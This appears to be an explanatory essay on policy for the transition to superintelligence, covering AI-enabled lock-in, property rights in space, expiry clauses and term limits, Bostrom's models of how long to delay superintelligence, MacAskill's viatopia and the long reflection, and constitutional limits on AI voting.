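Some people who expect superintelligence think that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and other preparations will not matter. If it is aligned, it will solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept part of this argument. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, because it will probably arrive late in the transition. They think people should start work on a problem now if at least one of these conditions holds:

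1. The problem will arise before AI can help to solve it.
2. The best opportunity to deal with it will end before AI can help.
3. Early work would make good AI advice available sooner or to more people.

People could seize power too early for AI advice to prevent it. A small group could use AI well short of superintelligence to take over a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because AI can more easily help people who already have power than seize power alone.

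Good advice also has to reach the people who need it. Procurement and privacy rules may keep officials from using the best systems, and politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty. A company could build an AI adviser to flatter its users or to challenge them. People have to make these choices before they can safely rely on the advice.

Sometimes the best early step is to postpone the problem. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems until they have had time to work out how to govern settlement.

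### Why opportunities end early

Early rules tend to last. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms may affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The previous agreement of similar importance had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

Other opportunities end early because preparation takes time. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed up the process much while people do the negotiating. Replacing a leader is also slow. If change were ten times faster, a four-year presidential term would span forty years of change at today's pace, so voters might choose the president for the whole transition without knowing it.

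Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Philosophers call this uncertainty a veil of ignorance. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning a race to superintelligence, and the winner takes everything. Suppose also that each values a share *s* of the world's power and resources at √*s*, so each additional gain is worth less than the one before. An equal split is then worth 0.71 to each, while the race is worth 0.5, so both should agree to share. But a country that puts its chance of winning above 71 per cent would rather race, and a country that has already won has no reason to share. The two countries would therefore have to sign early and find a way to hold the winner to the agreement.

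The same is true within a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, but people who later come close to such control will resist any new limits.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a space treaty signed now could be worse than one written later with help from superintelligent AI. That is a good argument against a permanent treaty, but a temporary one could later be replaced.

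MacAskill thinks a good deal about the future will be settled this century. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third over that period. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as the settlement of space or institutions enforced by AI. The figure is his personal judgement, and nobody can measure it.

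### How a regime could last indefinitely

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to change. Human regimes have so far remained changeable because rulers die, soldiers change sides and each generation reads the founding texts differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) could remove these causes of change.

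A regime could build AI systems that held its values and store exact copies of them in many places. If a later system began to drift, the regime could compare it with the originals and correct it. Religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy their texts exactly, but each new reader could still interpret them differently. An exact copy of an AI system would also preserve how the original interpreted the regime's values, so the regime could ask it what to do when new situations arose.

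Copying preserves information well because the copies can correct one another. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance a year of developing an error in a given passage, a single copy would almost certainly contain an error within a thousand years. If the regime instead keeps five copies and restores the passage every year to the version that most of them share, the chance that at least three develop errors in the same year is about one in 100,000. The passage then has a 99 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. This assumes that the errors are independent, and a hacker who reached all five copies at once could defeat the scheme.

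Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought that an institution built in this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, assuming no rival could overthrow it. Goldstein and Salib point out that this argument depends on one "dominant institution" with "uncontested military and economic dominance" and plenty of advanced AI.

Other technologies could make change harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments could use AI to find dissenters through surveillance and lie detection. Believers might alter their own minds, or their children's, to make losing their faith almost impossible. Two countries might have AI systems enforce a treaty forever, even if both later regretted it.

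### First claims in space

A country could become dominant without a war by taking resources that nobody uses yet. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so anyone who collected even a small part of the rest could outgrow everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia has remained powerful through great upheavals since then, largely because of that land.

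The United States may soon have a similar advantage in rockets. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying. They also consider whether the United States could use that lead to lock rivals out of space, and how the rivals might fight back.

Claims on other stars could last even longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach. Sending a one-kilogram probe towards each of them at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun produces in a minute. Nobody knows how to build such a probe, which would have to carry enough machinery to start a new civilisation. If people did build them, and if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first to arrive could keep those systems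 indefinitely.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it does not clearly settle who owns what a company mines there. Since 2015, the United States has let its citizens own what they extract. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement and restricting resource grabs. A summary of the essay, *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, proposes that countries read the treaty as clearly outlawing "seizers keepers", the rule that whoever grabs a resource owns it. MacAskill and Moorhouse have also raised common ownership and equal shares for everyone alive now or in the future, without endorsing either.

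Goldstein and Salib prefer ordinary private property in medium-sized pieces, even if the first to arrive get them. Nobody has much reason to invest in a resource that everyone owns in common, and if ownership is split into tiny pieces, any owner can hold up a project. If mining an asteroid needed the consent of 200 owners, each 98 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all would agree would be less than 2 per cent. Goldstein and Salib also think early claims matter less than people fear, because owners trade, inventors find substitutes for whatever owners hoard, and governments can break up monopolies.

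Their objection to tiny pieces does not apply to equal shares of the income. A public body could auction 30-year mining leases and pay every person the same dividend. The winning companies would control large sites, and no individual could block a project.

Their example of Standard Oil also applies less well to space. The company lost its dominance in a country whose government was strong enough to break it up. A state that seized most of the Sun's energy would have no stronger government above it, and it is hard to think of a substitute for energy. The Russian example is closer, and Russia still has most of the land.

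### Trade between owners who always want more

Goldstein and Salib rely on trade to move resources to new owners. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that trade may do little for parties whose valuation is linear (they value the millionth galaxy as much as the first) and who do not discount the future (they value a galaxy in a million years as much as one today). Few people value food or houses this way, but some might value the number of happy lives in the universe or monuments to themselves this way. As people get richer and satisfy their other wants, they may spend more on these.

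Suppose party A owns 100 star systems and party B owns 80, and each wants as many as possible for its own purposes. If A gives B ten systems, B gains what A loses. Any swap of equally good systems leaves both where they started, and any unequal swap makes one of them worse off, so there is no trade that both would accept.

Trading across time does not help either if B is as patient as A. If B were impatient and valued systems in the next century half as much as systems now, A could lend it ten systems now in return for the use of 15 in the next century. A would gain five. B would gain ten now and lose 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 later, for a net gain of 2.5. But if B is as patient as A, it would lose five, so it would refuse.

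Innovation makes trade possible again. For example, A could invent a way to get 50 per cent more value out of every system and sell it to B for ten systems.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| No invention | 100 | 80 |
| A gives B ten systems | 90 | 90 |
| A keeps the invention to itself | 150 | 80 |
| A sells the invention for ten systems | 165 | 105 |

Trade has now made both sides richer, as Goldstein and Salib say it can. But it has not spread ownership, since A's lead in star systems has grown from 20 to 40. The gains would also stop if inventors ran out of useful ideas, which Goldstein and Salib accept could happen.

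Specialisation works in a similar way. Suppose both sides need a new engine and a new computer before they can settle distant galaxies. A needs 10 years to design the engine and 30 to design the computer, while B needs 30 for the engine and 10 for the computer. Working alone, each needs 40 years. If each designs only what it is faster at and they exchange designs, both are ready in 10. Goldstein and Salib point out that even perfectly patient parties value the 30 years they save, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies move out of reach every year.

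The number lost is small, however. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the part of the universe people could ever affect shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. A 30-year delay would put about 60 out of 10 billion galaxies beyond reach. That is an enormous amount of matter but a negligible share of the total, so this kind of trade would hardly change how good the future is.

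Larger gains are possible if the parties want something in common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a case in which people mainly want simulations of themselves, but everyone also values a good called "consensium" a thousandth as much. If a million people each spend one unit of resources on simulations of themselves, each gets a value of 1. If they all spend it on consensium, each gets a million units worth a thousandth apiece, or 1,000. But anyone who secretly spent their unit on themselves would gain 1 and lose only a thousandth, so the agreement would need enforcement, much as public services need compulsory taxes.

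A compromise can also combine different goals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a dispute between people who want to end the suffering of wild animals and ecologists who want to preserve nature. If they fight, each side has an even chance of getting everything it wants, which it values at 100, so its expected value is 50. If the animal welfarists deal with only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, each side might be guaranteed a value of 60. Compromise is harder when the goals are similar but exclusive, as when two people want to fill the universe with temples to different gods. They have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

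When people bargain, someone who does not care about animals could also threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. Courts that enforced contracts between owners would also have to prevent such threats.

### Whether anyone could become dominant

Goldstein and Salib respond to the lock-in argument by saying that no dominant institution of this kind has ever existed, so the main question is whether one could arise. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist to prevent that. If advanced AI emerges in liberal democracies, Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for such an institution to arise.

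Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that most of the world's powers might together create a permanent institution whose goals reflect a bargain between them. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the powers would agree. Contracts, laws and elections already let people commit themselves for shorter periods, so it is unclear why anyone would want a bargain that could never change.

Defenders of the lock-in argument reply that history is a poor guide here because every past empire needed human soldiers and officials, and a future one might not. They add that rapid growth could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two countries follow the same path a year apart, and each country's output doubles in 12 months, then in six, then in three, then in six weeks. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is twice as rich as its rival. Ten and a half months later, it is almost nine times as rich.

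Two rivals that fear each other might also prefer a permanent truce that neither can leave. A truce with a known end date gives each side a reason to arm before it ends.

Lock-in might not require one institution to dominate the world. If defence is easier than attack, several regimes could each become permanent in their own territory, and the existence of other regimes elsewhere would not make the people inside any freer. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson describes how values might also stop changing without anyone taking control, because competition among many parties had selected the fittest ones. He criticises MacAskill for confusing this with a takeover by an immortal power.

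Goldstein and Salib also argue that locked-in values might do less harm than people expect. Markets serve people's preferences even when everyone is selfish, so the future could go well without further moral progress. They concede that this is less reassuring if a good life consists of something other than satisfied preferences. The argument also depends on whose preferences count, because if AI systems can suffer and a permanent law treats them as property, markets will serve the preferences of their owners.

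Goldstein and Salib are right that lock-in depends on institutions as well as technology. But the institutions that prevent dominance would have to survive the transition, when a leader could most easily escape their control by using loyal AI soldiers and officials. That makes it more urgent to strengthen these institutions beforehand.

### Expiry clauses, amendment rules and term limits

Three ordinary legal devices can keep a decision from becoming permanent. An expiry clause ends a law or power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. An amendment rule sets out how people can change a constitution or treaty. A term limit forces an officeholder to leave after a fixed period.

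| | If nobody acts | Who can prolong the arrangement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry clause | The law or power ends | A majority that votes to renew it | Renewal can become routine |
| Amendment rule | The rule stays | A minority big enough to block change | It protects bad rules as well as good ones |
| Term limit | The officeholder leaves | Anyone able to change or ignore the limit | It does not remove companies or AI systems |

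Expiry clauses are useful against a president who wants to keep a power. He can veto the repeal of an ordinary law that gives him the power, but if the law has an expiry date, either house of Congress can end the power by refusing to renew it. Renewal can be too easy, though. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the US government 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

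An expiry clause also fails if the ruler controls the body that votes on renewal. Hitler's Enabling Act was due to expire in 1937. By then he controlled parliament, which renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and in 1943 he extended it himself by decree.

Temporary rules can make agreement easier. In 1964, countries set up Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, under interim agreements, which they replaced in 1973. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* notes that countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary. Countries that distrust each other over AI or space might accept a five-year treaty but refuse a permanent one, though even five years could be too long in a fast transition.

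Amendment rules have the opposite effect, because they keep a rule in place unless a large majority wants to change it. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so the 13 smallest, with less than 5 per cent of the population, could block one. Making change this difficult helps protect elections, but it is dangerous when a rule may prove mistaken. For example, Goldstein and Salib want constitutional limits on AI voting so that nobody can win an election by making millions of copies of an AI. If people later concluded that AI systems deserved a larger say, those limits would be hard to remove.

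A rule can instead be hard to change for a fixed period. The US Constitution barred any amendment ending the slave trade before 1808. Its purpose was shameful, but a similar clause could protect a limit on AI votes for twenty years and then let an ordinary majority reconsider it.

Term limits would matter more if medicine let rulers live much longer, since death has ended many dictatorships. But term limits last only if other rules make them hard to remove. In 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the president's two-term limit. Term limits also don't apply to AI systems, so the same model could advise one president after another. O'Keefe has proposed that Congress could approve government AI systems for only a year at a time, which would partly fill this gap.

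The best protection therefore depends on whether a rule grants power or limits it. New powers should expire unless the legislature renews them, so that they lapse if it is deadlocked. Limits on power should be hard to amend and should not expire, because a deadlocked legislature would fail to renew them and the ruler would no longer be bound by them. Rights to space resources could also expire, as mining leases do, although a company would have little reason to invest near the end of its lease.

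A lease works only if someone can take the property back. If settlers a hundred light years away refused to leave, news of their refusal would take a century to reach Earth, and they might be able to defend themselves against anyone sent to remove them. The rules for settlements that far away have to be in place before the first probe leaves.

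## Weighing the transition against the long-run future

Almost everyone who would live under rules for distant space settlements has yet to be born. Getting those rules right could matter more than anything else people do this century if future people's interests count as much as ours, but the rules hardly matter if only people now alive count. Whose interests count also affects how long to delay superintelligence to make it safer, because better medicine from superintelligence might have saved some of the people who will die during the delay.

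### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives are lost while humanity delays settling space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. With technology he thought feasible, the energy of one star could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind would take about 10^17 operations a second. One star could therefore power 10^25 minds at once, and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lived for a century, every century of delay would mean 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second of delay.

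People who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person can use Bostrom's lower estimate. If 10 billion biological humans could live around each star, a second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being and counts each additional happy life as a gain. Delay reduces that sum, which can seem an overwhelming reason to hurry, but galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible well-being. An existential catastrophe would lose most or all of it, by destroying intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limiting its potential.

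Suppose the future could last a billion years. Starting a year late loses one billionth of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains 10 million years on average, so it would justify a delay of up to that length. A one-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than one ten-millionth of a percentage point. The expansion of the universe makes little difference to this comparison. Ord estimates that one part in five billion of the reachable universe moves out of reach each year. At that rate, the one-point cut would make up for about 50 million years of lost reach.

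Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss caused by delay, but later writers often use it for the loss that extinction would cause, as *Astronomical waste* points out.

His conclusion depends on two moral premises: that creating happy people is good in itself, and that their happiness counts equally whenever they live. It does not depend on the exact number of stars or minds. Many people reject the first premise. On a person-affecting view, we owe something only to people who exist or will exist anyway, so extinction is bad because of what it does to them. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the harm would then be the loss of about 40 years of life for each of six billion people. That would be terrible, but of roughly the same order as the losses from poverty and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian also has a reason to want advanced technology soon if some people now alive might survive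 to enjoy its benefits.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom returned to that view 23 years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the arrival of superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone at once would raise life expectancy if

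(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is easy to misread because it concerns an average. If 97 per cent of people died and the other 3 per cent lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement. Bostrom also points out that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. His later models account for this aversion to risk, and their results support somewhat more caution.

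The more useful question is how long to wait. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay at all if the fraction in square brackets is 1 or less. The third column of the table applies this formula. The last column gives the best delay for a total utilitarian who expects a future of a billion years and no other threat to humanity during the wait.

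| Risk today | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for a total utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | 147 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 160 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 27 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 173 years |

The two columns differ so much because individuals die far faster than civilisations. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, so most of the people a long wait was meant to protect would die during it. Humanity as a whole can wait longer, but the delay in the second row would fall from 160 years to 29 if other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation and superintelligence would remove them.

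In the third row, both would wait at least two and a half years. A legislature can therefore create a power to hold back a finished system for a year or two without first settling whether future people count, but it would need to settle this before deciding on a delay of several decades.

People alive today would also disagree. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone with 10 years left to live should want no delay, while someone with 70 years left should want to wait more than five years. Bostrom adds that poor or ill people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually mean less waiting.

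He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. A pause at that point could achieve more than an equally long pause years earlier. He therefore advises developers to build the system quickly, then take perhaps a few months or a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." They should launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. This requires the government to understand the tests and the company to abide by the results.

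In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading is fair to the first half of Bostrom's advice but not to the second. The first half is also the weaker, because Bostrom's analysis leaves out everyone who might live later. According to his preface to the online version, he had planned a companion analysis that counted them but set it aside. In the discussion under the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct but might include it in a "moral parliament" of several views.

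Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might think it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push research into secret military projects. A body strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could become oppressive, or the ban could become permanent. He thinks a pause is less risky if the leading company chooses to pause while it is ahead, because the pause then ends when rivals catch up. But such a pause is far too short for the risks in the last row of the table.

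### Surviving and flourishing

Bostrom's 2003 argument reduces to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" MacAskill thinks this leaves out half the problem, because humanity could survive and still have a much worse future than it could have had. His *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) therefore distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* defines surviving as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and flourishing as the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The expected value of the future is roughly the product of the two.

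Suppose the chance of surviving is 80 per cent, and a future in which we survive is on average a tenth as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best possible. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10 per cent. Improving the average future in which we survive from 10 to 15 per cent of the best possible would raise it to 12 per cent, with the threats unchanged. But if survivors could already expect 90 per cent of the best possible, survival would be the larger problem.

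The argument depends on how good the future is likely to be by default, which nobody has reliably estimated. MacAskill thinks flourishing offers more to gain than survival and receives less attention, but is probably harder to influence. He concludes that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against the view that people who care about the long run should work only on existential risk. They argue that this focus makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. That might be true if any society that survived would eventually discover the right values and act on them. But if the future can end up at 20 or 60 per cent of its potential, laws that move it from one to the other matter even if they don't affect survival.

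Part of this dispute is about words. A world permanently stuck at 10 per cent of its potential would have suffered an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which includes any drastic and permanent loss of potential. MacAskill would say it had survived without flourishing. The real disagreement is over smaller differences, such as whether to spend effort on raising a good future from 60 per cent of its potential to 70. The distinction is useful for legislators even so, because a government could prevent every AI disaster and still leave most of the benefits to a small ruling group.

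### Discounting and poor foresight

These calculations all change if future benefits count for less than present ones. Suppose we discount the future by 1 per cent a year simply because it comes later. Delaying the whole future by a year then reduces its value by about 1 per cent, so a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk is worth a delay of one year instead of 10 million years. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that his argument would still hold with some discounting, but a rate of 1 per cent a year is too high for it.

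There are good reasons to discount money, which people can invest, and benefits that might never arrive. Caring less about people just because they are born later is harder to defend. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, someone in 1026 would have counted one life then as equal to about 21,000 lives today, a judgement few of us would accept.

Voters and governments care little about people who may exist in future millennia, and not much more about living people in other countries, as one commenter pointed out in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Laws that help only people in the distant future are therefore unlikely to pass. Limits on executive power and protections against AI accidents have a better chance, because they also help current voters.

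Discounting has a different effect when only present people count. In Bostrom's 2026 model, a 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the 8-month delay in the table to about 2.6 years, because most of the years that superintelligence could add are far in the future, while the risk of dying in a launch is immediate. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead favour launching sooner.

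A more serious difficulty is that we rarely know what our actions will do in the long run. Suppose a campaign for a pause has a 51 per cent chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by driving research into secret laboratories. On average it cuts the risk by 0.02 percentage points, which in a billion-year future is worth a delay of 200,000 years. If the odds are reversed, the campaign raises the risk by the same amount on average. Nobody can tell these two cases apart, yet the calculation would justify enormous effort for the campaign in one case and against it in the other.

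Most effects also fade. If a reform has a 1 per cent chance each year of being reversed, it lasts a century on average, which is one ten-millionth of a billion years. Only changes that are very hard to undo can affect a large part of the future. Extinction is the clearest example, and lock-in may be another.

These difficulties are a reason to prefer measures whose first effects we can observe, and to distrust anyone who justifies a definite harm now by a speculative benefit in a million years. They do not show that future people are unimportant. Preventing a coup or testing a model before release would be worth doing for the sake of people alive today, and both probably help later generations too.

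### Viatopia

If we cannot foresee the best future, it is unclear what the transition should aim for. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill rejects two answers. The utopian answer is to describe an ideal society and try to build it, but most past utopias look dreadful to later generations. The other, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to fix the most urgent problem, then the next. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together and solving one may worsen another. For example, faster AI brings cures sooner but leaves less time for safety.

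He proposes aiming for viatopia, an intermediate state from which society is likely to reach a near-best future. A society can work towards this without knowing its final destination, just as people lost in the wilderness can climb to high ground and look around. It would probably want wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and ways to avoid war. It would also keep many options open and arrange its debates so that better arguments tend to win.

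The newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia in a footnote as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a very well-informed observer would judge it today. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 90 and a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies.

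The exact definition does not quite match the informal one. A society that was certain to reach 50 but could never do better would qualify, although it would not be on its way to a near-best future. The threshold is also impossible to measure, so a government could use only the list of features, most of which would appeal to people unfamiliar with viatopia.

MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* and the concept of viatopia share another gap. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that descriptions of good futures tend to leave out how to get there. These descriptions are little help if someone seizes power during the transition.

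### The long reflection

Viatopia generalizes the long reflection, an older proposal by Ord and MacAskill. Under that proposal, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out its values before taking irreversible steps such as settling other stars. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that it could be worth spending many centuries on this.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a paradox in the plan to reflect before making irreversible decisions. To make catastrophe very unlikely, people would probably have to decide how to govern the world, how to deploy AI and what to allow in space, which are the decisions the reflection was supposed to inform. Someone would also have to decide when the reflection was over.

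Hanson objects that somebody would have to stop everyone else from acting during the long reflection. Only something like a world government could prevent any country or company from changing things irreversibly for centuries, and it might never give up that power. The reflection could then cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. This is a strong objection to a reflection that lasts centuries and covers everything, but a temporary treaty against launching interstellar probes would need far less power to enforce.

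Goldstein and Salib object that free societies grow and that growth changes them. They calculate that growth of 3 per cent a year would make the economy roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. They argue that a society that wanted to spend those 200 years preparing for radical change would have to block the growth that causes such change.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. World output has grown about a hundredfold since 1820, yet people still reconsidered their values, abolishing legal slavery and giving women the vote in most countries. But growth also produced nuclear weapons, so those two centuries were not safe from calamity. A long reflection would have to prevent certain dangerous or irreversible actions, which would slow growth in some industries without stopping it everywhere.

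A reflection of a few decades could easily coexist with ordinary economic growth, but one of "many centuries" could not unless growth slowed greatly. At 3 per cent a year, the economy grows 1.8-fold in 20 years, 369-fold in 200 and 2.6-million-fold in 500. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent a year, the 369-fold increase would take only about 23 years.

MacAskill has since moved away from the long timetable. He writes that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might take little calendar time. Goldstein and Salib consider a version in which an AI does millions of years of human reasoning in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people reject. A government could impose those conclusions, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue for them in public, where people might ignore it. The second option is slower and may fail, but people could keep correcting the AI's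 mistakes.

### Liberal institutions instead of a destination

Goldstein and Salib prefer to choose good institutions rather than aim for a particular long-run outcome. *Liberalism Forever* argues that markets under democratic government remain the best way to manage even a future with superintelligence and settlements around other stars. They examine whether such a future would weaken the usual arguments for markets and for democracy.

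They think most arguments for markets would still hold. A central planner with superintelligence could process far more information than Soviet planners did, but much of what people know about their own wants appears only when they choose between real goods at real prices. AI could also make contracts cheaper to negotiate and enforce, so people could settle more conflicts by bargaining. And if people lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, even selfish people would have reason to care about the distant future.

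Goldstein and Salib's case for democracy is more mixed, by their own account. One classic argument is that voting combines what many people know. If 101 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better option and decide independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If new technology made every voter 99 per cent accurate, voting could add at most one percentage point. Goldstein and Salib accept that this would weaken the argument. It could also weaken, in a way they do not discuss, if all the voters consulted the same AI model. The voters would then repeat the model's mistakes, and a majority of a million might be no more accurate than one voter.

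The argument that democracy prevents revolution would also weaken if loyal AI systems made revolution impossible. Democracy's ability to correct errors would matter more when nobody knows what will work and a dictator might live for centuries. Voters can correct errors without knowing which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and can remove the people in charge. Democracy could also help a wider variety of people and AI systems live together while disagreeing about values.

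Goldstein and Salib call many writers on the long-run future "faint-hearted liberals" because their proposals sound liberal in general terms but could become illiberal in practice. Their main example concerns viatopia and compares a small, well-meaning group that seizes power with a society that keeps its markets and democracy. The values below are shares of the physically possible maximum.

| | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value | Chance of reaching the 50% mark |
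|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning coup | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Liberal society | 100% | 45% | 45% | 0 |

The liberal society is much better on average, but only the coup can reach 50 per cent. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which a supporter of viatopia should choose, and whether the answer would change if the liberal society were worth only 15 per cent, which is still more than the coup's average of 10 per cent.

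The example is a good warning against maximising the chance of passing a threshold, but it is not entirely fair to MacAskill. His definition describes a target without implying that anyone should pursue it whatever the consequences. Someone who wants the highest expected value can accept the definition and still choose the liberal society. The coup would have the higher expected value only if its chance of success were above 90 per cent, or above 30 per cent in the version where liberalism is worth 15.

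The example also uses a different benchmark from MacAskill, who measures a society against the best feasible outcome. That outcome may be well below the physical maximum. If it were worth 80 per cent of the maximum, a viatopia would need only 40 per cent, so the liberal society, at 45 per cent, would qualify. It would fail only if the best feasible outcome were worth more than 90 per cent of the maximum. MacAskill also counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome, so someone who objects to coups can say that no future produced by a coup is near-best.

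The example is too favourable to liberalism in one respect, though, because it assumes that a liberal society is certain to last. Even if it could fail, and failure were worth nothing, the liberal strategy would still have the higher expected value as long as its chance of success was above 22 per cent. But the example's numbers are invented and cannot be used to estimate that chance during a rapid transition, when a leader might no longer need soldiers, officials or taxpayers.

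Goldstein and Salib accept that long-term liberalism may be one kind of viatopia, and most of MacAskill's concrete proposals are liberal. Where the two approaches differ, liberalism is easier for officials to apply, because they can see whether courts are independent and elections are fair. It helps less with choosing between liberal policies, such as how long to delay superintelligence. Those choices still require a judgement about how much weight to give future people.

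### Voters that can be copied

Goldstein and Salib want some changes to present institutions. Their hardest case is AI voting. A child takes eighteen years to reach voting age and often disagrees with its parents, but a company could copy an AI system in minutes and train every copy to share the company's politics. Suppose 150 million people vote in an election, each AI also gets a vote, and running an AI long enough to qualify costs $100. Anyone with a little over $15 billion could then outvote all the humans.

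If a rich minority could buy a majority, democracy would lose most of what makes it useful. A leader would need the support of whoever owned the most computing power, and would have little reason to provide public services for anyone else. The vote would also no longer make promises of redistribution believable.

Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies, most of which they would put in the constitution. One is to deny the vote to AI systems that only do what a particular person wants, since that person already has a vote. This is sensible but hard to enforce, because a company could train an AI to hold the company's opinions sincerely. An official would have to judge whether the AI's preferences were its own.

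Another remedy is to cap the AIs' combined share of the vote. If the cap were 10 per cent and all the AIs voted together, they could still decide any election in which the leading side had less than about 55.6 per cent of the human vote, which includes most close national contests. The cap would prevent AIs from governing alone, but whoever controlled them would still have enormous influence.

The law could also limit how fast AIs reproduce, or require each new copy to differ at random in its political views. Random variation would make it harder to create a loyal bloc, and the copies' effects would partly cancel out. But someone would have to choose the range of permitted views, and that choice could decide elections. This problem is worse for another suggestion, that the law might require developers to give new AIs basic liberal values. Even if the government chose liberal values, it would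 be designing the values of its voters, which liberals have long opposed.

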